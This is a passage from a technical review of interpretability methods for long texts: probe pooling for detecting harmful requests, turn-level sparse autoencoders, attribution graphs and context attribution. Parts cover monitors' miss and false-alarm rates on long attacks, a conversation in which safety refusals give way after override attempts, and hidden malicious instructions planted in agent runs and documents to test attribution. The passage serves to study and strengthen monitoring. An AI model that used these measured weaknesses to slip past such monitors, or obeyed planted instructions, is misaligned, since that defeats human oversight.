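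| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Rolling attention | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because, apart from the random starting point, they differ only in the pooling rule used at test time. Both use a linear probe trained with mean pooling, but one replaces the mean with a moving average when the probe is tested. With that change, the probe went from missing nearly every attack to catching nearly every attack, but it raised about 27 times as many false alarms.

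The paper introduces its new rules by stating that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long prompts. In its results, however, the standard attention probe raises no false alarms and misses most attacks. Dilution would produce this result, since the weights are shared among all the tokens. Rolling attention avoids dilution because it shares its weights among only ten tokens, however long the prompt is.

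Attention pooling can handle long inputs if its training data include them, but the activations for such prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Rolling attention achieved nearly the same result with only short training prompts. On 12 datasets where the training and test texts were alike, ordinary attention was among the best pooling rules, with a median AUROC of 0.975.

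Token scores learned under one pooling rule may not suit another. Kramár and colleagues also tested MultiMax, which computes several scores for each token, takes the maximum of each over the text and adds the maxima. A probe trained with attention but tested with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Training with MultiMax from the start reduced this to 7.76%, and the probe missed 0.4% of attacks.

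They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from attention pooling and ended with rules based on maxima. Its final design flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.76% of attacks. The search used errors on long prompts as feedback, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts alone.

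The small differences between the best probes mean little. The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, where 3.03% would be seven missed attacks and 1.73% would be four. No whole number of misses out of 231 gives 1.34%, so the probe trained on long prompts may have been tested on a different set.

The results also depend on the threshold. In a second analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Rolling attention then flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts but missed 9.96% of attacks. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks that mean and attention pooling missed, a possibility that error rates at a single threshold can't rule out.

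### False alarms from technical words

A rule that follows the highest scores is vulnerable to harmless texts full of alarming vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this problem in conversations about biology and chemistry, where experts and attackers use many of the same terms. Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens. If $\bar z_t$ is the average for the window ending at token $t$, the pooled score in training is the mean of the eight highest windows:

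$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t, \qquad K = 8 .$$

They also add a penalty for uneven scores within a conversation:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t} .$$

Here $p_t$ is close to 1 for high-scoring windows and close to 0 for low-scoring ones, and $\mu$ is the average of the $\bar z_t$ weighted by $p_t$. The penalty applies only to harmless conversations, because a harmful one may contain evidence in separate places. Applying it to both kinds made detection worse.

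He and colleagues describe the first change as requiring several windows to support a verdict together. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the windows overlap. If one token scores 160 and its neighbours score 0, each of the 16 windows that contain it averages 10, so the top eight also average 10. A single token can still determine the pooled score, so the benefit may come from how the rule changes training.

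The benefit in biology was large at low false alarm rates. Compared with an earlier probe that gives the highest-scoring windows most of the weight, ordinary AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. He and colleagues also computed AUROC over only the false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, where random guessing scores about 2 out of 100. This score rose from 65.4 to 78.8 with the top eight windows, and to 82.2 with the penalty as well. In chemistry, the same changes raised it from 78.9 to 81.7, which is within the variation between training runs.

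The scores depended as much on the choice of harmless texts as on the pooling rule. Rolling attention, the rule that succeeded on Gemini, scored 93.4 on this measure when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 19.6 on a set of harmful and harmless biology conversations. The new probe scored 96.0 and 68.3 on the same two tests. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini study contained ordinary coding requests, so the study's low false alarm rates may not carry over to long documents about security.

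He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts, including crossword clues and spelling corrections, that mention things such as toxins and dangerous microbes. Every probe did worse on these, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most probes also wrongly flagged conversations in which players asked for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Alarming words appear throughout such conversations, so requiring evidence from several places doesn't help.

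### One position or many

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give a different reason for pooling. Each activation contains compressed information about earlier tokens, and they argue that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. They state this as a premise, not a finding. It has to be a claim about what a small probe can extract, since in principle the last activation identifies the whole prompt.

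They trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a news event would turn out to be correct. Besides mean and attention pooling, they used covariance pooling,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (L^\top x_t)(R^\top x_t)^\top ,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that reduce each activation to a few numbers. The products record which properties occur together. Suppose one text has two properties on the same token and another has them on different tokens. The average activation can be identical for both texts, but the average product is higher for the first.

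The covariance probe ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). However, the probe's probabilities were closer to actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Attention probes ranked forecasts about as well as covariance probes but were overconfident.

On mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues probed only the last token before the answer. For a model without extra training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best measure that did not use activations. A single position can therefore be very informative when it comes just after the relevant reasoning.

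A probe that works at the last token may not work as well at other tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted directions at the last token to detect true answers and positive reviews in three language models. When they applied the same directions to every token and kept the maximum score, AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment.

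When they refitted the direction on averaged activations, the loss on truthfulness was at most 0.016. For sentiment, the averages did slightly better than the last token, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not fit a direction on all tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that taking the maximum is a bad rule in general. It does show a problem with heat maps that apply a last-token probe to a whole text, because most of their colours come from positions where the probe was never fitted.

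### What a token heat map explains

A token heat map colours each token by its score. Together with the pooling rule, it can fully explain the probe's decision. Mean pooling uses the average of the scores, and max pooling uses only the highest one. For attention pooling, the map should show each token's weight times its score, $a_t z_t$, because a high score with almost no weight contributes almost nothing. Even covariance pooling allows an exact map, because its final score is an average of one number per token.

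A map of token scores explains very little without the rule used to pool them. The two linear probes on Gemini could produce the same map for a long attack, yet one would almost always classify it as harmless and the other would almost always flag it.

Smoothing makes it harder to locate the evidence. He and colleagues plot scores after a moving average with $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives the current token only a tenth of the weight. In text B, the smoothed score would keep rising through the ten relevant tokens and peak at the last, so a reader who looked only at the highest-scoring token would find the end of the passage.

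The cause of a probe's score can also lie outside the words coloured in a heat map. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains a deception probe on pairs of conversations that differ only in an opening instruction to be honest or deceptive. In both, the assistant begins the same true statement. The probe reads only the words of that statement, which make up 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. Any difference between the two heat maps must come from the instruction, although the maps colour only the statement.

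A heat map explains much less about the probed model's decision. The Gemini probes read only the prompt. If the model refused a prompt once and complied with the same prompt another time, the token scores would be the same both times and could not explain the difference.

The direction that best detects a concept may also have little influence on what the model does. Researchers test this by adding the direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, and observing how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions while keeping the side effects on unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes.

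The formula for the best linear detector suggests why. The detector points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each class. Suppose a concept shifts two uncorrelated numbers in the activation by 1 each, and their variances within a class are 1 and 0.01. The detector gives the second number 100 times the weight of the first because it is less noisy. A token can therefore get a high score from a number that reliably indicates the concept but has little effect on the model's output.

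*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* found the same split between detection and steering for deception and high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophancy result seems to depend partly on the training data. Researchers therefore have to test for each behaviour whether a probe's direction influences the model.

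Changing the input gives more direct evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the forecasting model's prompt, or added a misleading one, and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's stated probability. Across 1,792 such edits, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions agreed in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the directions still agreed 79% of the time.

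The probe's score thus contains information about the forecast that the written reasoning sometimes lacks. But the score and the forecast may be correlated because both depend on the article, even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. The correlation is also with the pooled score, so it doesn't show that the highest-scoring tokens affected the forecast most.

### Correct verdicts and the tokens behind them

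Detector comparisons measure verdicts on whole texts. If researchers keep the token scores fixed and change only the pooling rule, they can show how much the verdict depends on the rule. Comparing probes trained separately with different pooling rules shows less about this, because each rule also affects the token scores the probe learns to produce.

If a probe flags a long attack because of a suspicious function in one of the repositories, that still counts as a detection. The false alarm rate roughly indicates how often this happens, since the harmless prompts contain similar code. Rolling attention flagged 1.23% of them, so few of its detections are likely to come from the code alone. The probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax caught every attack but also flagged 43.97% of harmless prompts, so the surrounding code could account for many of its detections.

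A probe that responds to the harmful request may still give its highest score to later code, because later activations contain information from earlier text. Kramár and colleagues placed each request at a known position, so researchers could use their prompts to check whether the window with the highest score overlaps the request. Comparing requests at the start with requests at the end would show whether the highest score moves into the code that follows.

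## Describing whole turns and documents with features

Like a probe, a standard sparse autoencoder works on single tokens, so its output grows with the length of the text. With 128 active features per token, a 250-token reply produces 32,000 feature activations in one layer, and a 27,000-token document produces about 3.5 million.

Researchers can shorten the list by pooling each feature's activations, as they do with probe scores, using the sum or the maximum. But pooling can't reveal a property that no feature captures. A token autoencoder learns to rebuild the activation at each token, much of which concerns the current word and what comes next. This training does little to encourage a feature that tracks whether a whole reply is correct. In the example of the highest number without a 9, the token features captured the digits but not the error.

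### Training on averages

Der and colleagues change only what the autoencoder receives. For a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they average the activations $x_t$ at its tokens and train the autoencoder to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x}))\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{enc}$ turns a vector into a few active features and $\mathrm{dec}$ turns the features back into a vector. Word-level details vary between tokens and mostly cancel out, while topic and tone affect many tokens and remain. The drawback is dilution, as with mean pooling of probe scores.

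A nested version keeps both levels in one autoencoder. The first $h$ features have to rebuild the average on their own, and all the features together have to rebuild each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathrm{dec}_h(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})_{0:h}) - \bar{x}\|^2 .$$

Der and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and gave each group half of the 32,768 features. They also tried two separate autoencoders, one for $\bar{x}$ and one for the differences $x_t - \bar{x}$. Separate autoencoders are unsuitable for tracing causes because adding the same vector to every token changes the average but not the differences, so a change to a turn feature can never show up in the token features.

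The table gives each autoencoder's error, which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors divided by the squared length of the original. A perfect copy scores 0 and an output of all zeros scores 1.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate autoencoders | 0.128 | 0.212 |

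The turn-averaged autoencoder reconstructs single tokens worse than an output of all zeros would. The token autoencoder also does poorly on averages, which differ from the single activations it was trained on. The nested version is close to the best in both columns.

It also had an active feature for wrong answers in the digit example. It is less clear whether such features detect the error itself. The turn feature's strongest examples were wrong answers to similar puzzles, such as a claim that 99 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. If the chatbot nearly always fails these puzzles, a feature for the type of puzzle would have the same examples and get the same description. Encoding the sentence again with the correct answer, 88, would help show whether the feature detects the error or the type of puzzle.

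### Identifying a text and describing it

Der and colleagues compared the features in two ways on 2,000 turns. In the first test, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten texts. In the second, it read a summary of the turn and two lists of feature descriptions, and chose the list that described the turn more completely.

| Features | Right text among ten | Comparisons won on completeness |
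|---|---|---|
| Token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The two results are compatible. One unusual word can identify a text, and the maximum preserves it. A complete description has to cover many aspects of the text, most of which other texts share.

However, the second test depends on language models throughout. Sonnet designed the summary format, filled it in and judged the comparisons. Only six of the 24 fields concern content, and the rest cover things such as tone, structure and audience. Sonnet also had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the turn, so the summary contains little that could match a feature for a specific word. A language model also wrote the feature descriptions, using whole turns for turn features and highlighted tokens for token features.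 Part of the turn features' lead may therefore come from how the model described them.

The judge's settings also affected the results. In a separate check with Sonnet as the judge, turn features won 83.1% of comparisons, but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the first words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get a fixed format. With a smaller judge, Haiku 4.5, the same change raised the win rate from 62.7% to 82.7%. Der and colleagues concluded that Sonnet was judging almost at random when its first words were supplied. This is plausible, but a win rate near one half doesn't prove it. Swapping the two lists to see whether the judge keeps its choice would be a better check.

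They also computed the similarity between feature descriptions and summary fields without a judge. Turn features again came first (0.663), but the nested features, which had ranked fourth with the judge, were a close second (0.658).

Some descriptions are misleading. When the researchers told the chatbot to invent facts confidently, the turn feature whose activation rose most compared with honest replies had the description "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events".

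### Features that stay active

Researchers can also keep the token as the unit and train some features to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the features for high-level content. These have to rebuild as much of each activation as they can, and the remaining features add the detail. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ the cosine similarity of two vectors. An extra term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens across a batch of $N$ texts:

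$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})} .$$

The term is small when a token's features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, features that never changed would also make the term small. The full loss also includes the symmetric version of this term.

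On two small language models, the temporal features reconstructed activations almost as well as standard features did. Probes that used only a few features identified the subject of an exam question better with temporal features than with standard ones, and identified parts of speech about equally well with either.

The features also revealed a flaw in a dataset of paired replies that people had labelled as chosen or rejected. Features for formal language and transition words were more active in rejected replies, a difference that seemed unrelated to safety. Although no feature description mentioned length, this difference led Bhalla and colleagues to look closer and find that rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for chosen replies.

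It is less certain that the reserved features really are the persistent ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the training and found no clear difference in how long the two groups' signals lasted. On the smaller model, the high-level group even changed more abruptly than the low-level group, the reverse of the original result. The paper's own method lets each feature $j$ learn how long to last:

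$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)} ,$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's new activation at token $t$ and $h_j^{(t)}$ its running state. With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, half of the state is gone after one token, and with $\lambda_j = 0.99$, after about 69. A probe that used the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one whose features the researchers had selected with the help of subject labels. But short descriptions fitted the slowest 1% of features less well than the fast ones (0.79 compared with 0.89 on the larger model). The features that best tracked the subject of the text were therefore the harder ones to put into words.

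Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained token, temporal and averaged autoencoders on the same billion tokens, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens for the averaged ones. They drew 1,000 features at random from each and counted those whose strongest examples mostly shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation could explain. The share was 17.2% for a standard token autoencoder and 34.8% with averaging, so nearly two-thirds of the averaged features still failed the test.

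They also tested whether features could find backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the averaged features found 66% of cases, compared with less than 5% for the standard and temporal token features. This result doesn't depend on a judge's preference between descriptions, but it measures missed cases and not false alarms.

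Another version encodes the average of one chunk and predicts the average of its neighbour, which the encoder never sees. A subject shared by the two chunks helps with this prediction, but passing details of wording do not. Wang and colleagues used the features to search for another passage from the same document that had few words in common with the first. The right passage was among the top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder, the best token-level method.

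The evidence for single reasoning steps is more mixed. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains features to represent only what a step adds to the steps before it. On school-level mathematics problems, these features predicted whether a step was correct in 79% to 81% of cases, compared with 74% for pooled token features. On harder problems, the token features were slightly more accurate, at 87% against 83% to 86%. The step features were far better at predicting a step's length, as expected, because they are trained to reconstruct the step's text.

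Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly represent such properties while they write. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a separately trained network extracts the features after reading the finished step.

### Tracing a reply through earlier turns

An attribution graph estimates how features influence one another from layer to layer and how they affect the output as a result. The graph quickly becomes unreadable when it uses token features. For ten turns totaling 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 active features per layer for each token or turn, a token graph has about 128,000 possible nodes and a turn graph has about 5,000.

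In Der and colleagues' version, the edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in a later layer has the weight

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t) .$$

The activation of $A$ at token $t$ is $\alpha_{A,t}$. The product $\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$ estimates how much $B$'s average input would rise if the model's activation at token $t$ moved one unit in $A$'s direction. Suppose $A$'s turn has two tokens, and this product is 0.2 at the first and 0.4 at the second, for an average of 0.3. A turn feature with an activation of 3 has that value at both tokens, so its weight is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. A token feature with the same direction, but with an activation of 6 at the first token and 0 at the second, has a weight of $(6 \times 0.2)/2 = 0.6$.

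Der and colleagues tested whether such graphs point to the right text. They wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions that each targeted one paragraph. For each question, they measured the target paragraph's share of the attribution and subtracted its share under a neutral question. The share rose for all eight questions, which would happen about once in 256 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

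The increases were small, though, between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points with turn features. For a multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below the 8.3% it would get if all 12 paragraphs had equal shares, so someone with only that graph would not have picked it out. Token and nested features gave nearly the same increases, so turn features made the graph smaller but not more accurate on this test.

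Turn features were more useful in a conversation of 14 turns, in which the chatbot refused a user's requests, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and the researchers then traced a path by hand from the repetitive output back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The token graph led to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

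The researchers preferred the first path because it makes a better story. They chose both the single conversation and the path themselves. An unhelpful description such as "JSON" also doesn't prove that the feature had no influence.

Der and colleagues tested the edges more systematically. They added one unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured how the target feature changed. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, across 300 conversations and all three kinds of features, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The direction of the change nearly always matched the sign of the edge. Token features had the best rank correlation between edge weights and measured effects, nested features had the best linear correlation, and turn features had weaker correlations. The correlations fell as conversations got longer.

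The comparison was somewhat unfair to all three because an edge weight includes the source feature's actual activation, whereas the intervention always adds one unit. In the two-token example, adding one unit to either feature would raise $B$ by about 0.6, even though their edge weights are 0.9 and 0.6.

Two further measures, completeness and replacement, apply to the graph as a whole. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for what is missing. Completeness is the share of influence on the nodes that comes from features and input words rather than from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from the input to the output that avoid error nodes. Nested features scored highest on both measures, followed by token features. Turn features, which won the comparisons of descriptions, scored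 lowest and so left the most of the model's computation unexplained.

### Features of a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied features to a much larger whole. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another, and studied how its behaviour changed over 25 rounds of training. The record of one game is about 50,000 tokens long, and their main analysis covered 900 games.

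The researchers passed the records through a different language model, Gemma 3, which already had a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features. For each feature, they pooled the activations over the player's own messages and reasoning in a game and correlated the result with the training round. Many strongly correlated features meant little on their own, so the researchers had a language model discard the uninteresting ones and group the rest by theme. For example, references to Napoleon, aristocratic titles and talk of empire together suggested that the player was increasingly adopting an imperial persona.

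Yan and colleagues tested such hypotheses by giving language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asking which came later. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 feature groups (90%) and 9 of 20 single features (45%), but for only 3 of 14 hypotheses (21%) that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games. One excerpt in each pair came from a passage that showed the behaviour in question, which makes the task easier than judging ordinary excerpts. However, they report a similar average gain when they drew both excerpts at random.

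People's ratings of the hypotheses poorly predicted how useful they were. Three developers of the game environment rated hypotheses from summaries most helpful (0.90 out of 1), ahead of those from feature groups (0.85) and single features (0.63). In a second study, 32 volunteers did the task with the two excerpts. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Hypotheses from feature groups raised accuracy in 7 of 12 cases, but those from summaries did so in only 1 of 6.

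The effects varied widely. Volunteers were always right when they had read that the player increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area", but only 20% of the time when they had read that it used more foreign languages, partly because several of the excerpts contained none. The individual figures are rough, since there were 277 responses for 18 hypotheses. The failures can also be explained by the difference between an excerpt and a whole game. A statement such as "the player is eliminated early less often" may be true of whole games, but an excerpt of 250 tokens can hardly show it.

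Yan and colleagues then put ten hypotheses from feature groups into the instructions of an untrained player. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14.2%. The paper describes ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, but its test statistic matches twenty of each. If there were ten of each and the reported spreads are standard deviations, the p-value would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The player also received all ten hypotheses at once, so the result can't show which ones helped.

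The feature for correctly ending a phase of the game changed sharply from round 6 in the successful training run, but stayed flat in a second run that failed to improve. The rewards of the two runs separated only at round 9. A single feature could therefore be a useful early warning, though the evidence comes from one pair of runs.

### Descriptions and causes

A feature can describe a reply correctly without having helped to produce it. A language model writes from left to right, so the average over a reply includes activations from after the model made the important choices. In the digit example, it includes those at "95" and at the full stop, which the model computed after choosing the number. A feature for wrong answers could therefore reflect the mistake without having caused it. The Diplomacy features are further removed from the player's decisions, because they come from another model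 that read the transcripts afterwards. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left causal relationships largely untested.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers replayed agent runs that contained hidden malicious instructions through a small monitor model. Slow features kept a clearer trace of these instructions than standard features did, up to 350 tokens later. Pushing the monitor's activations along the slow features' directions made it more likely to answer that there had been an attack. This intervention shows that the features affected the monitor's verdict. It does not establish what caused the agent's decisions, because the agent was a different model, and the paper does not claim any effect on its actions.

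Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, set stricter conditions for attributing a failure. They had to find the first wrong token in the answer and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path, and the model had to clearly prefer the wrong token. Only 17.0% of failures on long agent tasks and 40.7% on mathematics problems met these conditions. The other failures may have had causes that these rules excluded, but they contained no clear choice between two tokens that could be explained.

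Turn features could help with such failures if researchers tested how they affect the reply. In the 14-turn conversation, researchers could suppress the feature for attempts to override safety rules and have the chatbot regenerate its last reply. If it still produced repetitive nonsense, the path through the graph would explain the ending poorly, even though it summarizes the conversation well.

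## Deleting passages and resampling reasoning steps

Researchers can test what an answer depended on by removing a passage from the text the model reads and measuring how likely the model still is to give its original answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of an input that led a model to write a particular statement. In its experiments, the parts are mostly sentences. A high score means that a sentence influenced the statement, not necessarily that it supports it. For example, if a model misreads a correct sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts what the model wrote.

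### Random deletions and a linear model

Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the input and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model would write its original answer from what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate the influence of all sentences together:

1. Delete a random half or so of the sentences, and repeat this with many different random choices.
2. Each time, record the probability $f(v)$ that the model assigns to its original answer.
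3. Fit a linear model to the results, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The left side uses log-odds because a sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, but a probability can't. For a text of 98 sentences that a model used to answer a question about Antarctica's weather, 32 runs with random deletions were enough, because few sentences usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and most statements had only a handful of relevant sentences.

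They also defined the two tests that later work has mostly used. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the sentence scores predict the answer's probability under new random deletions. Researchers add up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

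The method using 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out effects, gradients, attention weights and text similarity with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Both tests work by deleting text, so they favour methods that do the same.

Planted instructions can be used to test attribution because researchers know which sentence should score highest. The sentence with the hidden instruction got the top score in 98.9% of 91 successful attacks on Llama, and in 90% and 85% of two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi. In one case counted as a miss, Phi refused to summarise an article that contained an attack, and the top score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi also refused when Cohen-Wang and colleagues left the attack out, so the top-scoring sentence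 was the real cause of the refusal.

### Repeated facts and facts that need each other

If two passages each state the answer, both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, as in the OR example. Random deletions can reveal their effect, because the other passage is also missing in half the runs. If the model answers correctly whenever at least one passage remains, each passage's weight on the probability scale is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. But if the model needs both passages to answer correctly, each weight is also $1/2 - 0 = 1/2$. These weights, like Shapley values, therefore don't distinguish OR from AND.

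Repetition makes the problem worse. With $m$ interchangeable passages, each gets a weight of $1/2^{\,m-1}$, which is 1/16 when there are five. The penalty on small weights may then set all five to zero, so a fact can look irrelevant because the document repeats it many times.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured both problems by whether the model answered correctly. They gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, with six relevant passages each. The gain from context is the accuracy with all six passages minus the accuracy with none. They computed the share of this gain that remained when the model saw only the top-ranked passages, and the share lost when only those passages were removed. The table gives both shares for Qwen3-32B.

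| Method | Top passage alone | Top passage removed | Top three alone | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out effects, TracLLM combines similar scores with a search through the text, and TokenShapley uses the model's internal vectors. All four found passages that were nearly sufficient on their own but that the model could nearly do without. The three passages TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole gain, but the other three could still recover more than half of it.

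Answers that need several passages should show the reverse pattern, with a large loss when a passage is removed and little recovery when only one is kept. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model had to name an artist who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The four highest-scoring sentences had similar scores, from 1.46 to 1.82. Two described the album, one introduced the musician and one listed the artists he had worked with. A reader can tell from these sentences that the answer combines the album with the list, but the scores would look much the same if the four sentences had repeated one another.

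### Facts the model already knows

Knowledge stored in the model can also substitute for a passage. Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on a set of documents. For each question, three of the six passages came from those documents and three came from documents not used in fine-tuning. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings.

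Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from randomness in the methods.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to distinguish passages the model had already learned from passages new to it. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold did not help.

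They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because they expect a passage that supports the answer to keep its score even if the model has learned the passage's content. That conclusion is debatable. Deletion measures how much a particular model's answer depends on a passage, and a model that has learned a fact can answer without the passage. A low score is then correct, since the passage had little effect on the answer. It would still be a mistake to treat the passage as irrelevant and delete it, because it may be the only evidence a person has for checking the answer.

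### How many model calls are enough

Liaw and colleagues prove that, for a prompt of $n$ tokens and a fixed chance of success, the number of model calls needed to estimate all leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ is at most on the order of

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

They also prove that no method limited to querying the model's output and certain derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor, though a method that uses the network's internal structure might.

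The algorithm replaces deletion with a dial. Each token has a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), which reduces the attention that other tokens pay to it. The answer's log-probability then becomes a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series splits it into terms. The term $T^{(r)}$ describes how $r$ changes act jointly. The result requires stability, which means that for every $B > 0$ and every $r \ge 1$,

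$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The later terms are then small enough to ignore. The algorithm estimates the others from derivatives in random directions, and makes exact deletions for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

With the constants in the proof, achieving an error of $\alpha(4)/64$ with a 1% chance of failure takes about 74,000 calls, most of which need more compute than an ordinary run. The proof therefore guarantees no savings on prompts with fewer passages than that, although the algorithm may do well with far fewer calls. The evidence that a language model meets the stability condition is very limited, since it comes from the first four Taylor terms on one prompt of 12 short passages. Liaw and colleagues calculated exactly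 the effect of deleting the passage with the answer, estimated the other 11 effects, and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Evidence spread over most of the text

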